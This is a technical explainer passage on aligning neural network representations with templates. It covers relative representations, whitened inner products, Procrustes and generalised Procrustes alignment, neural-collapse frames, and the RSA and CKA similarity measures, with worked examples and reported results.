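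Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) report results consistent with this in *From Bricks to Bridges*. They stitched two image encoders with 768-dimensional activations. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.05 with 2 anchors to 0.59 with 100, 0.72 with 300 and 0.80 with 1,280, and stayed at 0.80 with 2,000.

Redundant anchors add little information, and k copies of one anchor carry no more than a single copy. Moschella and colleagues compared random anchors with points as far apart as possible, points near cluster centres, and frequent words. Spread-out anchors preserved neighbours best and cluster centres gave the highest cosine similarity, but random anchors were nearly as good and needed no extra computation. Adding more anchors can also cause problems while the encoder is still training. In a graph classification task, some runs collapsed, and accuracy did not always rise with the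 number of anchors.

### What the similarity function decides

The similarity function determines the equivalence class. Euclidean distances to the anchors don't change under rotation or translation, but they grow when the whole space is scaled up. Manhattan distance adds up the differences along each axis, and Chebyshev distance takes the largest one. Neither changes under translation or a reordering of the axes, but both can change under a general rotation.

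Cannistraci and colleagues tested whether one of these functions always works best for trained networks. They trained several kinds of autoencoder five times each and measured how similar the five sets of relative representations were under each function. The best function varied with the architecture and the dataset. No single function was always best in comparisons of pre-trained image and text models either. These results are evidence against the 2022 paper's assumption that training runs differ mainly by changes that preserve angles.

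Their solution, which they call a product of invariances, is to compute relative representations with all four functions, pass each through a small trained network and add up the results. On a graph dataset, this raised stitched accuracy from 0.53 with cosine alone to 0.77. With one of the image encoders on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 0.53 with the best single function to 0.58. But when the image encoder RexNet was stitched to a decoder trained on a vision transformer, the combination reached 0.45, compared with 0.50 for cosine alone. Combining the functions with a self-attention layer instead gave only 0.17 on this pair. Fine-tuning part of that layer on the stitched model raised the score to 0.75, but the stitching is then no longer zero-shot.

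A "product of invariances" that lists all four similarity profiles stays the same only under changes that preserve all four. General rotations alter the Manhattan distances, and translations alter the cosines. This leaves only reorderings of the axes and sign flips, along with uniform scaling if we normalise each profile. Used directly as a template, the list would therefore be much stricter than cosine alone, despite what its name may suggest. The gains in stitching most plausibly come from the trained network, which can give more weight to whichever profiles are useful and stable, since they cannot come from a larger equivalence class.

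### Back to absolute coordinates

Stitching with relative representations requires a decoder trained on them, so it can't use the many decoders that already exist. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) avoids this by fitting a map directly from one model's activations to another's. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, keep the anchors and undo the last step instead. If A_Y holds the target model's anchors, scaled to length 1, they compute

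Y = X_rel (A_Yᵀ)⁻¹,

where X_rel holds the relative representations from the source model. When A_Y isn't square, they use a pseudo-inverse, which gives the best approximate solution.

In the earlier example, suppose the source model gives (0.6, 0.8) and the target model's anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). We need the point whose inner products with these anchors are 0.6 and 0.8, which is (−0.8, 0.6). This point has the same direction as the rotated activation, (−4, 3), but not its length of 5. Maiorca and colleagues rescale such points to the typical length in the target space. To justify this, they ran tests in which they set all activations to various lengths. Accuracy barely changed for small classifiers with standard nonlinear functions such as ReLU, but it fluctuated for one that used a cosine instead.

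Nearly parallel anchors make the inversion unstable. If two anchors of length 1 are about 6 degrees apart, an error of 0.01 in one cosine can move the recovered point by about 0.1. Maiorca and colleagues therefore discard anchors that are too similar to the others, repeat this from different random starts and average the results. On a question classification task, they found that a stable inverse mattered more than having many anchors.

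With this method, existing classifiers worked on other encoders' activations. Average accuracy was 0.92 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.95 for classifiers on their own encoders. The gap was wider on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 (0.62 compared with 0.82) and on news articles (0.55 compared with 0.70). In a test on sentences in four languages, the translated activations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the correct English ones. This result is less convincing than it looks, because two different English sentences had an average similarity of 0.93.

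### Learned anchors and whitening

That figure of 0.93 is evidence of a weakness in cosine similarity. In many transformers, activations vary much more along some directions than others and lie in a narrow cone. The cosines between them are then all close to 1, so different inputs get almost the same relative representation. To address this, *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) changes both the anchors and the similarity function.

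The PARAM method makes each anchor a weighted average of the activations of many inputs, so it is less sensitive to how any one model happens to place a particular input. For each model, the activations of the same K inputs form the rows of a matrix S, and the anchors are the rows of PS. The weights in each row of P are positive and add up to 1, and P is the same for all models. Training adjusts P so that the anchors cover the data, point in different directions and have similar lengths. An optional extra term in the training objective uses several models at once and brings their relative representations of the same input closer together.

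They replace the cosine with the whitened inner product,

s(h, a) = (h − μ) Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)ᵀ,

where μ is the mean activation and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary along each direction and how they vary together. Dividing by the covariance gives all directions the same variance. Unlike the cosine, the score keeps information about the length of h.

It also stays the same under any invertible affine map, which is an invertible linear map followed by a shift. If every activation h becomes hB + c, then h − μ becomes (h − μ)B, a − μ becomes (a − μ)B and Σ becomes BᵀΣB. The new score is

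(h − μ) B (BᵀΣB)⁻¹ Bᵀ (a − μ)ᵀ = (h − μ) B B⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ B⁻ᵀ Bᵀ (a − μ)ᵀ,

and the factors of B cancel. The anchors transform correctly too, because the weights in each row of P add up to 1.

In practice, Svendsen and colleagues mix 15 per cent of a matrix that has the same variance in every direction into the covariance matrix. This step, called shrinkage, makes the inverse more stable when the covariance estimate is noisy. The score is then still invariant to rotation and shifts, and almost exactly to uniform scaling, but only approximately to other linear maps. Suppose the activations in the earlier example have mean zero and a variance of 1 in both directions. The whitened inner products of (3, 4) with the two anchors are 3 and 4. After we double the first axis, they are still 3 and 4 without shrinkage, but about 3.2 and 3.3 with it.

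The stitching test again measured the F1 score. It used 300 anchors and a classifier trained on another encoder's relative representations. P was trained without the test encoder. The last column gives the score of a classifier trained directly on the test encoder's activations.

| Test encoder | Classifier trained on | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitened | Test encoder's own classifier |
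|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 68.6 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| English | French | 75.9 | 88.2 | 90.3 |
| Chinese | English | 81.2 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| RexNet (images) | Vision transformer | 53.1 | 78.3 | 81.6 |
| Vision transformer | RexNet (images) | 77.7 | 91.6 | 93.2 |

The remaining loss is about 1.5 to 3.5 points, far less than in the earlier experiments. Neither change is enough alone. Whitening with random anchors often did worse than cosine with random anchors, and learned anchors made little difference with cosine.

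The comparison favours the new method in two ways. First, learned anchors need many more inputs with a known correspondence. On CIFAR-100, their performance levelled off only at 5,000 to 10,000 shared images, while random anchors used 300. Second, the baseline follows the 2022 procedure, which has no explicit centring, so part of the gain may come from subtracting the mean.

The paper also tests four small language models (two sizes of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma) without training any decoder. For each sentence, the researchers looked up the most similar relative representation in another model and checked whether it belonged to the same sentence. The match was correct in 82 to 96 per cent of cases with learned anchors and whitening, depending on the pair of models, compared with 0.3 to 10 per cent with random anchors and cosine similarity.

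These numbers come from only 3,300 English sentences, all generated from templates. The sentences repeat the same structures with different words, so the test shows little about how the models represent ordinary text. The set is also small relative to the models' activations, which have up to 2,048 dimensions. If there were no more sentences than dimensions, a score based on exact whitening couldn't tell unrelated models apart, and neither could any other score invariant to linear maps. Retrieval could then succeed for any sentence used in the anchors, because the shared weights in P would identify it. The test has more sentences than dimensions, and shrinkage reduces this effect, but repeating the test with deliberately mismatched sentences would show how much of the result comes from it.

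*ReLATE* (2026), which aligns image and text models, goes further and learns each anchor as a free vector in each model's space. This makes the method more flexible, but its anchors no longer correspond to particular inputs that a person could look at. PARAM's anchors are also hard to interpret, though less so, because each can blend thousands of inputs.

### From description to template

To turn a relative representation into a template, we decide in advance what similarities to the anchors each concept should have. If tᵢⱼ is the desired cosine between concept i and anchor j, the network can train on the additional loss

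Σᵢ Σⱼ (cos(hᵢ, aⱼ) − tᵢⱼ)².

For the ring of months, January and April can serve as anchors. January's profile is (1, 0), February's (0.87, 0.5), March's (0.5, 0.87), April's (0, 1) and July's (−1, 0). The 24 numbers in all twelve profiles fix the ring up to rotation in a space of any dimension. This is because the squares in each profile add up to 1, so no part of a month's direction can lie outside the plane of January and April. The squares in a profile such as (0.6, 0.5) add up to only 0.61, which would leave a component of length 0.62 free to point in any direction perpendicular to that plane.

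Some profiles are impossible. For example, no vector can have a cosine of 0.9 with each of two perpendicular anchors, because the squares of the two cosines would add up to 1.62, and they can't exceed 1. For any linearly independent anchors whose cosines with each other form the matrix G, a profile t is possible only if tG⁻¹tᵀ is at most 1 (and exactly 1 if the anchors span the space). Since the possible profiles depend on G, the template should also prescribe the similarities among the anchors. Otherwise training could move January and April closer together, and the profiles of the other months would no longer describe a ring.

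The anchors are activations of the network being trained, so they move as its weights change. Moschella and colleagues dealt with this by not passing gradients through the anchors, so each training step adjusts the other activations relative to the anchors' current positions. In the template for the months, only the terms that treat one month as an ordinary input and the other as an anchor would then adjust the angle between January and April.

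The profiles can come from an existing model instead of a drawing of a ring. Moschella and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks to classify the nodes of a graph and compared their relative representations with those of one accurate reference network. Over the course of training, accuracy and similarity to the reference had an average correlation of 0.955, excluding networks that never reached 50 per cent accuracy. They suggest using this similarity as a training signal that needs no labels. The correlation doesn't show that this would work, because the similarity may be only a by-product of learning the task well.

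A template could prescribe whitened inner products instead of cosines. It would then accept every affine image of the ring, including any ellipse, however long and thin, with its centre anywhere. That matches the freedom that the linear identifiability theorem leaves at a language model's output, and the stitching results suggest that it also suits differences between separately trained encoders. Like any template defined up to linear maps, it would preserve the order of the months but not the angles between them.

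## How does a Procrustes-aligned target work?

Procrustes alignment calculates the rotation between a network's activations and a template, whereas relative representations make it unnecessary to know that rotation. For activations X and a template T with the same number of columns, it finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises ‖XQ − T‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of XQ and T. The remaining difference measures how far the shape of X is from the shape of T, because no rotation or reflection can reduce it further.

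### Finding the best rotation

Multiplying out the squared norm gives

‖XQ − T‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖T‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀT),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is ‖X‖² instead of ‖XQ‖² because Q preserves lengths. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q is the one that makes the trace as large as possible.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes XᵀT as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal. The diagonal entries σ₁, …, σ_d are the singular values, and none is negative. Moving Vᵀ from the end of a product to the front doesn't change its trace, so

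tr(QᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(VᵀQᵀUS) = z₁₁σ₁ + … + z_ddσ_d, where Z = VᵀQᵀU.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which means Q = UVᵀ. The smallest possible loss is

‖X‖² + ‖T‖² − 2(σ₁ + … + σ_d).

Williams and colleagues credit this solution to Peter Schönemann, who published it in 1966. The time needed to compute it grows with the cube of the number of dimensions.

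Suppose the template T has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and X has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0). X is the template rotated anticlockwise by 90 degrees and doubled in size. The fixed-coordinate loss, ‖X − T‖², is 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. The Procrustes loss is ‖X‖² + ‖T‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values of XᵀT, which is 8 + 2 − 2(2 + 2) = 2. The best Q rotates X back to (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the remaining loss comes entirely from the difference in size.

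Han uses the same expansion to show how arbitrary the fixed-coordinate loss is. Rotating or reflecting X can give the trace any value from minus the sum of the singular values to plus the sum. In the example, the fixed-coordinate loss of the same two points could therefore be anything from 2 to 18, depending only on their orientation.

If size doesn't matter either, we can multiply XQ by a positive number s. The best s is the sum of the singular values divided by ‖X‖², which is 4/8 = 0.5 here, and the loss falls to zero. In training, s should multiply the activations, not the template. If we minimised ‖XQ − sT‖² instead, the network could reduce the loss to zero by shrinking all its activations to zero.

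### Training towards the nearest copy

To use the Procrustes loss in training, we compute the activations X, solve for Q and then move X towards TQᵀ. This matrix is the template rotated into the network's own coordinates, and of all the arrangements in the template's equivalence class it is the closest to X. The gradient of the loss with respect to X is

2(X − TQᵀ).

Training does not need to differentiate through the SVD, because Q already minimises the loss and a tiny change in Q has no first-order effect on the loss.

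In the example, TQᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The gradient has the rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), so a training step pulls both points straight towards the origin. The fixed-coordinate gradient, 2(X − T), has the rows (−2, 4) and (−4, −2), so a step using it would also rotate the points towards the template's arbitrary axes.

When some singular values of XᵀT are zero, more than one Q gives the lowest loss, but they all give the same target TQᵀ unless XᵀT has a lower rank than T. For example, a ring of months in 4,096 dimensions lies in a plane, so XᵀT has at most two non-zero singular values. If it has two, Q can treat the template's 4,094 unused dimensions in any way without changing the target. But if the activations for all twelve months lie on one line through the origin, the nearest ring can rotate freely around that line, and the target may jump from one training step to the next.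 A very small but non-zero singular value causes a milder version of the problem, since a small change in X can then rotate the target by a large angle.

### One rotation per batch or one for the whole run

Networks train on small batches, and the simplest method solves for a new Q in each one, which makes alignment too easy. Suppose a network maps both January and April to (1, 0), while the template has them at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each batch contains only one month, a separate rotation matches each month perfectly and the loss is always zero. With both months in one batch, the loss is 4 − 2√2, or about 1.17.

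Larger batches have the same weakness in wide layers. Two unrelated sets of 32 random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a fixed-coordinate loss of about 64. The best rotation reduces it to about 0.12, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes the two Gram matrices almost equal. A low Procrustes loss on a few points therefore isn't evidence of a shared shape unless shuffling the inputs gives a much higher loss. Williams and colleagues point out that looser equivalence classes need more inputs to prevent overfitting. In one of their tests, which treated every position in an image network's layer as a separate set of dimensions, the estimated distance between networks was still rising at 10,000 images.

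A persistent Q applies to many batches. We can get one by keeping a moving average of XᵀT during training and taking its SVD, or by penalising the distance between each new Q and the last. All inputs then have to fit the template under nearly the same rotation, even if they never appear in the same batch. Per-batch alignment guarantees this only if every pair of inputs appears together in some batch and every loss is exactly zero, because the full Gram matrices are then equal. If each batch has small errors, the shape of the whole set can drift from the template's.

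Using the same Q across batches also makes new activations easier to interpret. Multiplying an activation by Q gives its position in the template's coordinates, so we can see whether it lies near the template's point for January without aligning anything else. A researcher who trained with per-batch rotations can fit one Q to labelled activations afterwards, but training didn't ensure that a single Q would fit them all.

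A persistent Q has the drawback of resisting harmless rotations of the whole space. If we never update Q, TQᵀ becomes a fixed-coordinate template. How quickly to update Q is a practical choice.

### Templates and layers of different widths

The derivation requires X and T to have the same number of columns. Williams and colleagues either add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix or use principal component analysis to reduce both to the same width. If we pad a two-dimensional ring with zeros during training, the loss pulls the months' activations into a plane and penalises any other information they contain. Reducing the activations to two principal components leaves the other directions unconstrained, but the two directions of greatest variance may be unrelated to the calendar.

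We could also look for the two perpendicular directions in which the months come closest to a ring. Because Q then has only two columns, ‖XQ‖ depends on Q and the SVD formula no longer applies. The constraint is also very weak, so we learn little from a match about how the network arranges the months. For example, if twelve activations are all perpendicular to one another and have length at least √6 (about 2.45), we can always choose two directions in which they form a perfect ring of radius 1, in any order we like.

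### A distance between shapes

The square root of the Procrustes loss is a true distance between equivalence classes, provided the alignment can't rescale the points. It is zero only when one set of points is a rotation or reflection of the other, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality. Williams and colleagues prove this for any group of linear maps that preserve distances.

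For the triangle inequality, let A be the rotation that best aligns Z to X, and let B be the one that best aligns Y to Z. Then BA is one possible way to align Y to X, so

d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YBA‖ ≤ ‖X − ZA‖ + ‖ZA − YBA‖ = d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).

In the last step, ‖ZA − YBA‖ equals ‖Z − YB‖ because A preserves distances. Two networks within ε of the same template are therefore at most 2ε apart.

To ignore size as well, we can use the angle whose cosine is (σ₁ + … + σ_d) / (‖X‖ ‖T‖). This angle is zero in the example. It is also a true distance, but the more common "one minus the cosine" is not, because it can violate the triangle inequality. If X and Z are 10 degrees apart, Z and Y are 10 degrees apart, and X and Y are 20 degrees apart, one minus the cosine is about 0.015 for each of the first two pairs and 0.060 for the third, which is twice their sum. Williams and colleagues found such violations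 in about 10 per cent of the 100,000 pairs they sampled from a large collection of image networks.

Invertible linear maps don't preserve distances, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. If we whiten both sets of activations before Procrustes alignment, though, these maps don't change the resulting distance. This method is closely related to canonical correlation analysis. We can also allow fewer transformations. For convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image, Williams and colleagues propose rotating only the channels and leaving the positions in place.

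### Averaging several models into a template

The template can also come from a group of models. Generalised Procrustes analysis looks for one rotation Qᵢ per model and one shared template T that minimise the sum of ‖XᵢQᵢ − T‖² over all models. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, start from the plain average of the activations, padded with zeros to a common width, and repeat two steps:

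1. Rotate each model's activations to fit the current template, using the SVD.
2. Replace the template with the average of the rotated activations.

Neither step can increase the total loss, but the procedure may stop at a local minimum, so a different starting point could produce a different template. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) describes the result as a barycentre, the point in the space of shapes with the smallest total squared distance to all the models.

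Saha and colleagues tested how well the shared template aligns inputs they had not used to fit it. They took one model's activation for an input and checked whether the nearest activation in another model belonged to the same input. For 21 image classifiers and 5,000 images, it did in 64 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.02 per cent for guessing. For 12 language models and 300 inputs, it did in 55 to 97 per cent of cases.

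They conclude that the models' geometries "align closely" once rotations are removed, but retrieval only requires the right neighbour to be closer than the others. The average correlation between models along each dimension of the shared space was about 0.35 to 0.58. At a correlation of 0.5, one model's coordinate accounts for only a quarter of the variance in another's. The average may understate the agreement because it counts weak and strong directions equally, while Procrustes alignment mostly fits the strong ones.

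Agreement also varied between inputs. Typical, uncluttered images had similar positions in most models, but ambiguous ones did not. Ranking the images by agreement gave much the same order for different groups of trained models, but an unrelated order for untrained ones. Where models disagree, their positions partly cancel and the average moves towards the centre. An average used as a training template would therefore place ambiguous inputs closer together than any single model does.

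A consensus can fit worse than separate alignments. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compares a shared space for five models with maps fitted to each pair. In the middle layers, the pairwise maps retrieved the right input 56 to 67 per cent of the time, and the shared space did so 26 to 40 per cent of the time. The paper therefore uses a shared space only at the final layer.

Other versions allow more than rotation. *MOSAIC* (2026), which combines models that analyse images of tissue, also gives each model a scale factor. Some measure of overall size must then stay fixed, or shrinking everything to zero would give a perfect fit. *MOSAIC* then fits a regression from each model's activations to the finished template. The template preserves each model's shape up to rotation and scale, but the regression that maps new inputs into it can stretch them. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment*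 (2026) adds a correction after generalised Procrustes analysis, because rotations alone leave a mismatch in direction.

### Classifiers that follow the nearest frame

We can use image classifiers to test whether a template that can rotate is easier to train towards than a fixed one. When a classifier trains for long enough, its last hidden layer often shows neural collapse, in which the activations of each class gather around their mean and the class means spread out as evenly as possible. After we subtract the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths, and with C classes the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1). The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and the means of four form a regular tetrahedron. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

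Since the final shape is known, researchers have tried setting the classifier's weights to such a frame before training. Any rotation of the frame would work equally well, but the network has to turn its class means towards the chosen frame. In *Guiding Neural Collapse*, Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024) instead set the weights at every step to the frame nearest to the current class means.

Let the rows of H be the centred class means, scaled so that ‖H‖ = 1, and let M be a standard frame of the same total size, with C rows and C columns. The method finds the matrix R, with C perpendicular rows of length 1, that minimises

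‖H − MR‖² + (δ/2)‖R − R_prev‖².

The rows of MR become the classifier's weights, and the network then trains on the usual classification loss. R_prev is the solution from the previous step, and δ is 0.001. With a very large δ, the method would go back to using a fixed frame.

Markou and colleagues add the second term because M spans only C − 1 dimensions, which leaves R partly undetermined. They say training might otherwise switch between different frames. But the undetermined part of R has no effect on MR, just as the unused dimensions of the ring had no effect on TQᵀ. The frame itself is ambiguous only when the class means span fewer than C − 1 dimensions, for example because some classes have not yet appeared in the data.

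The method therefore keeps a moving average of the class means and puts every class in each batch where possible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the batches hold only 256 images, so the method temporarily uses the batch's overall mean for classes that haven't yet appeared. Markou and colleagues warn that this can make early training unstable.

The paper solves for R with an iterative algorithm, although one SVD would be enough. The norms of R and MR are constant, so by the earlier derivation, the best R is found by taking the SVD of MH + (δ/2)R_prev and replacing all the singular values with 1.

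The table gives the median test accuracy over five runs, in per cent, after 50 and 200 passes through the training data.

| Dataset and network | Learned classifier | Fixed frame | Nearest frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.5 / 84.0 | 80.6 / 84.5 | 81.8 / 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 86.7 / 90.3 | 71.0 / 72.5 | 88.3 / 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 45.9 / 51.3 | 45.4 / 48.0 | 48.4 / 50.5 |
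| CIFAR-100, VGG-13 | 60.8 / 67.5 | 60.1 / 62.8 | 62.4 / 67.1 |
| STL-10, ResNet-50 | 55.4 / 63.6 | 58.1 / 64.3 | 57.6 / 62.8 |
| STL-10, VGG-13 | 66.1 / 81.6 | 66.2 / 79.5 | 68.8 / 79.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 52.6 / 60.0 | 58.9 / 61.5 | 63.4 / 65.4 |

The nearest frame beats the fixed one in six of the seven rows after both 50 and 200 passes through the training data. Its advantage over a learned classifier is mostly faster training, since it leads in every row after 50 passes but in only three after 200. It finishes five points ahead on ImageNet, but Markou and colleagues cite an earlier result in which an ordinary classifier reached 65.5 per cent there after 350 passes.

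The largest gap between the two frames, on CIFAR-10 with VGG-13, should be interpreted with some caution. Test accuracy with the fixed frame ranged from 57 to 90.5 per cent over the five runs, so the network can fit that frame but often fails to. The fixed frame in these tests also lies along the first C coordinates of the layer, which may be an unusually awkward orientation.

The weights MR depend on the activations, so the classification loss has a second gradient that passes through R. This gradient vanishes for the Procrustes loss but not for the classification loss, because R minimises only the distance to the frame. Computing it raised memory use on CIFAR-100 from 2.7 to 18.9 gigabytes and was impossible on ImageNet. Markou and colleagues left it out on ImageNet and still obtained their largest gain over a learned classifier. On CIFAR-10, leaving it out made little difference to performance.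 Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing a nearby frame at each step, which needs almost no extra memory.

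## What does a constraint on pairwise distances or similarities fix?

A template can be a table of relations between items instead of a list of positions. For a ring of months with radius 1, the table might give the distance between every two months, which is about 0.52 for neighbours, 1.41 for months a quarter of a year apart and 2 for opposite months. In training, the loss compares this table with the corresponding table computed from the network's activations. Unlike Procrustes alignment, this doesn't require solving for a rotation, because rotating the activations doesn't change any entry in their table. The choice of relation determines which other changes to the activations also leave the table the same.

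### Inner products, distances and cosines

A table of inner products fixes each point's distance from the origin and determines the whole arrangement up to rotation and reflection, by the lemma on Gram matrices.

Distances between points leave the origin free as well, but nothing more. We can show this by recovering the inner products from them. The squared distance between points i and j is

d²ᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2 xᵢ·xⱼ.

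The first term is the same all along row i of the table, and the second is the same all the way down column j. If we subtract from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then add back the average of the whole table, both terms disappear. Statisticians call this double centring. As a matrix formula it is

B = −½ HDH, with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ,

where D is the table of squared distances and 1 is a column of n ones. B is the Gram matrix of the points after we subtract their mean. Two sets of points with the same distances therefore have the same centred Gram matrix, so they can differ only by a rotation or reflection and a shift.

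The points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) have squared pairwise distances of 2, 2 and 4. Double centring gives a matrix with rows (10/9, −2/9, −8/9), (−2/9, 4/9, −2/9) and (−8/9, −2/9, 10/9), which are the inner products of (1, −1/3), (0, 2/3) and (−1, −1/3). These three points form the same triangle with its centroid at the origin. The vectors from the origin to the first two points are no longer at right angles, but the triangle still has its right angle at the second point.

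A researcher can also use B to check whether a hand-made table of distances is possible. Points in d dimensions can have those distances exactly when B has no negative eigenvalues and at most d positive ones. For example, four concepts can't all be at distance 1 from one another in a plane, and three concepts can't have distances of 1, 1 and 3 in any space. If a researcher trains towards an impossible table, the loss can't reach zero, and the network ends up with compromise distances that the researcher didn't choose.

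A table of cosines is the Gram matrix of the points after we scale each to length 1. It fixes their directions up to rotation and leaves every length free. Twelve months at very different distances from the origin match the ring's cosine table as well as a perfect circle does, provided their directions are evenly spaced. Correlation, a common alternative in neuroscience, subtracts each vector's average coordinate before taking the cosine. A table of correlations therefore depends on the points' orientation and, as with LayerNorm, only rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place are certain to preserve it.

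### Comparing two tables

Neuroscientists adopted tables of relations because neurons in a brain have no known counterparts in an artificial network. McClure and Kriegeskorte (2015), in *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, trace the practice to a 2008 proposal by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. Their method, representational similarity analysis, shows both systems the same inputs, builds a table of dissimilarities for each, and correlates the entries above the diagonal:

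RSA(X, Y) = corr(dˣᵢⱼ, dʸᵢⱼ), over all pairs i < j.

Correlation doesn't change when we add a constant to every entry, so a perfect score allows more than a change of scale. If the entries are squared distances and we move each item a length c along its own direction, perpendicular to everything else, every squared distance grows by 2c² and the correlation stays at 1. But when c is large, all the items are almost equally far apart, and the ring of months is only a slight deviation from equal distances. With a rank correlation, a perfect score requires only that the distances come in the same order.

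Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares Gram matrices instead. For activations X and Y with their means subtracted, let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. This is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. Kornblith and colleagues use the identity between the two forms, which saves work when there are more inputs than dimensions because XᵀX is only d × d. CKA equals 1 only when K and L are proportional, so X and Y must have the same shape up to rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scale. Because of double centring, matching K also means matching the distances.

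Kornblith and colleagues report that CKA reliably finds corresponding layers in networks trained from different random initializations, where methods based on canonical correlation fail. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that a score near 1 between two layers of one network shows that their geometry is similar, but not that the later layer leaves the activations unchanged.

### What a high CKA can hide

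Suppose two models share one direction of variance 10, and each also has ten directions of variance 1 that are uncorrelated with anything in the other model. The shared direction holds half of each model's variance. The numerator of CKA is 10² = 100 and the denominator is 10² + 10 × 1² = 110, so CKA is about 0.91. The normalised Procrustes similarity, the cosine of the Procrustes angle, sums singular values without squaring them and gives 10/20 = 0.5. A CKA of 0.91 suggests close agreement, even though ten of each model's eleven directions are unrelated to the other model.

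*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives a general rule for how much similarity scores fall when one principal component of a dataset is replaced with noise of the same variance. The loss in CKA grows with the square of that component's variance, and the loss in Procrustes similarity grows with the variance itself. A ring of months with radius 1 has a variance of 0.5 in each of its two directions. Next to a shared direction of variance 10, scrambling the ring completely would reduce CKA only to about 0.995 and Procrustes similarity to about 0.91. A reader who cares about months would not notice the loss from either score, and CKA would be much more misleading.

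The same squaring affects training. When the loss is the squared difference between two Gram matrices, a missing direction of variance 10 adds 100 times as much to the loss as a missing direction of variance 1, compared with 10 times as much in the Procrustes loss. Both losses reach zero only when every direction matches, so the difference matters mostly because training stops before then.

Cloos and colleagues show this happening. They started with random noise and adjusted it with Adam until its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains was close to 1, which amounts to training towards a template without a network. The noise took on the recordings' strongest component early under every measure, but it took on the weaker components only at much higher scores under CKA than under Procrustes. On one set of recordings, a decoder got less information about whether the monkey was attending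 to colour or motion from data with a CKA near 1 than from the recordings themselves. On the same recordings, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

Cloos and colleagues also found no threshold for a good score that held across datasets. A Procrustes score (rescaled from the angle) above 0.5 might be enough for one set of recordings, while another needed more than 0.8. Random data with the same variances as the recordings gave good predictions of when each component would appear, so the pattern seems to depend on the variances rather than on anything special about brains. They acknowledge that their results reflect the behaviour of both the measure and the optimiser. A network's weights also restrict how its activations can move, whereas the noise could move freely.

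CKA can be high for unrelated models too. The diagonals of K and L hold squared lengths, which are all positive, so they partly agree whatever the models compute. For independent, normally distributed activations with equal variance in all d directions, CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.80 for 1,000 inputs and 0.29 for 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses an estimator that sets the diagonals to zero. It also computes CKA from small batches, because the ordinary method must hold the whole dataset's activations in memory.

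A single input can also produce a high CKA score. If two models' 100-dimensional activations on 1,000 inputs are unrelated, CKA is about 0.09. Making one input's activation 30 times as long as the others in both models raises CKA to about 0.97, although the activations for the other 999 inputs are still unrelated. The extreme coordinate values that Elhage and colleagues found in the residual stream could raise CKA in the same way, though by less, so researchers should check how much of a high score comes from a few inputs or directions.

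Conversely, CKA can change when little of importance has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found that in many cases they could easily alter a model's activations to change its CKA with another model while keeping its behaviour. They advise caution with measures of this kind. Because they made these alterations deliberately, their result doesn't tell us how often ordinary training produces such differences.

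Similarity values also depend on the choice of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested how many ImageNet images CKA needs before its values stabilize. Most versions of CKA needed about 10,000, but one that gives most weight to very small distances needed 30,000, because fine local detail depends more on the particular images.

### Teaching a network another model's distances

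McClure and Kriegeskorte turned the comparison into a training method, representational distance learning. A student network learns its own task while an extra loss pulls its distances towards those of a teacher:

(2/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i<j} (dᵢⱼ − tᵢⱼ)².

Here dᵢⱼ is the mean squared difference between the student's activations for inputs i and j, and tᵢⱼ is the same quantity for the teacher. The method applies this loss at several layers. The loss fixes size but leaves rotation, reflection and the origin free.

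In the main test, the teacher had learned to classify the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and the student learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The student's error was 30.7 per cent without the extra loss and 28.8 per cent with it. Error was 29.4 per cent when one layer of the student was first trained to predict the teacher's activations through a linear map, and 29.5 per cent when the student had extra classifiers at intermediate layers and no teacher. The gain over ordinary training is statistically clear, but the evidence that matching distances works better than these two alternatives is weak (p-values of 0.05 and 0.08).

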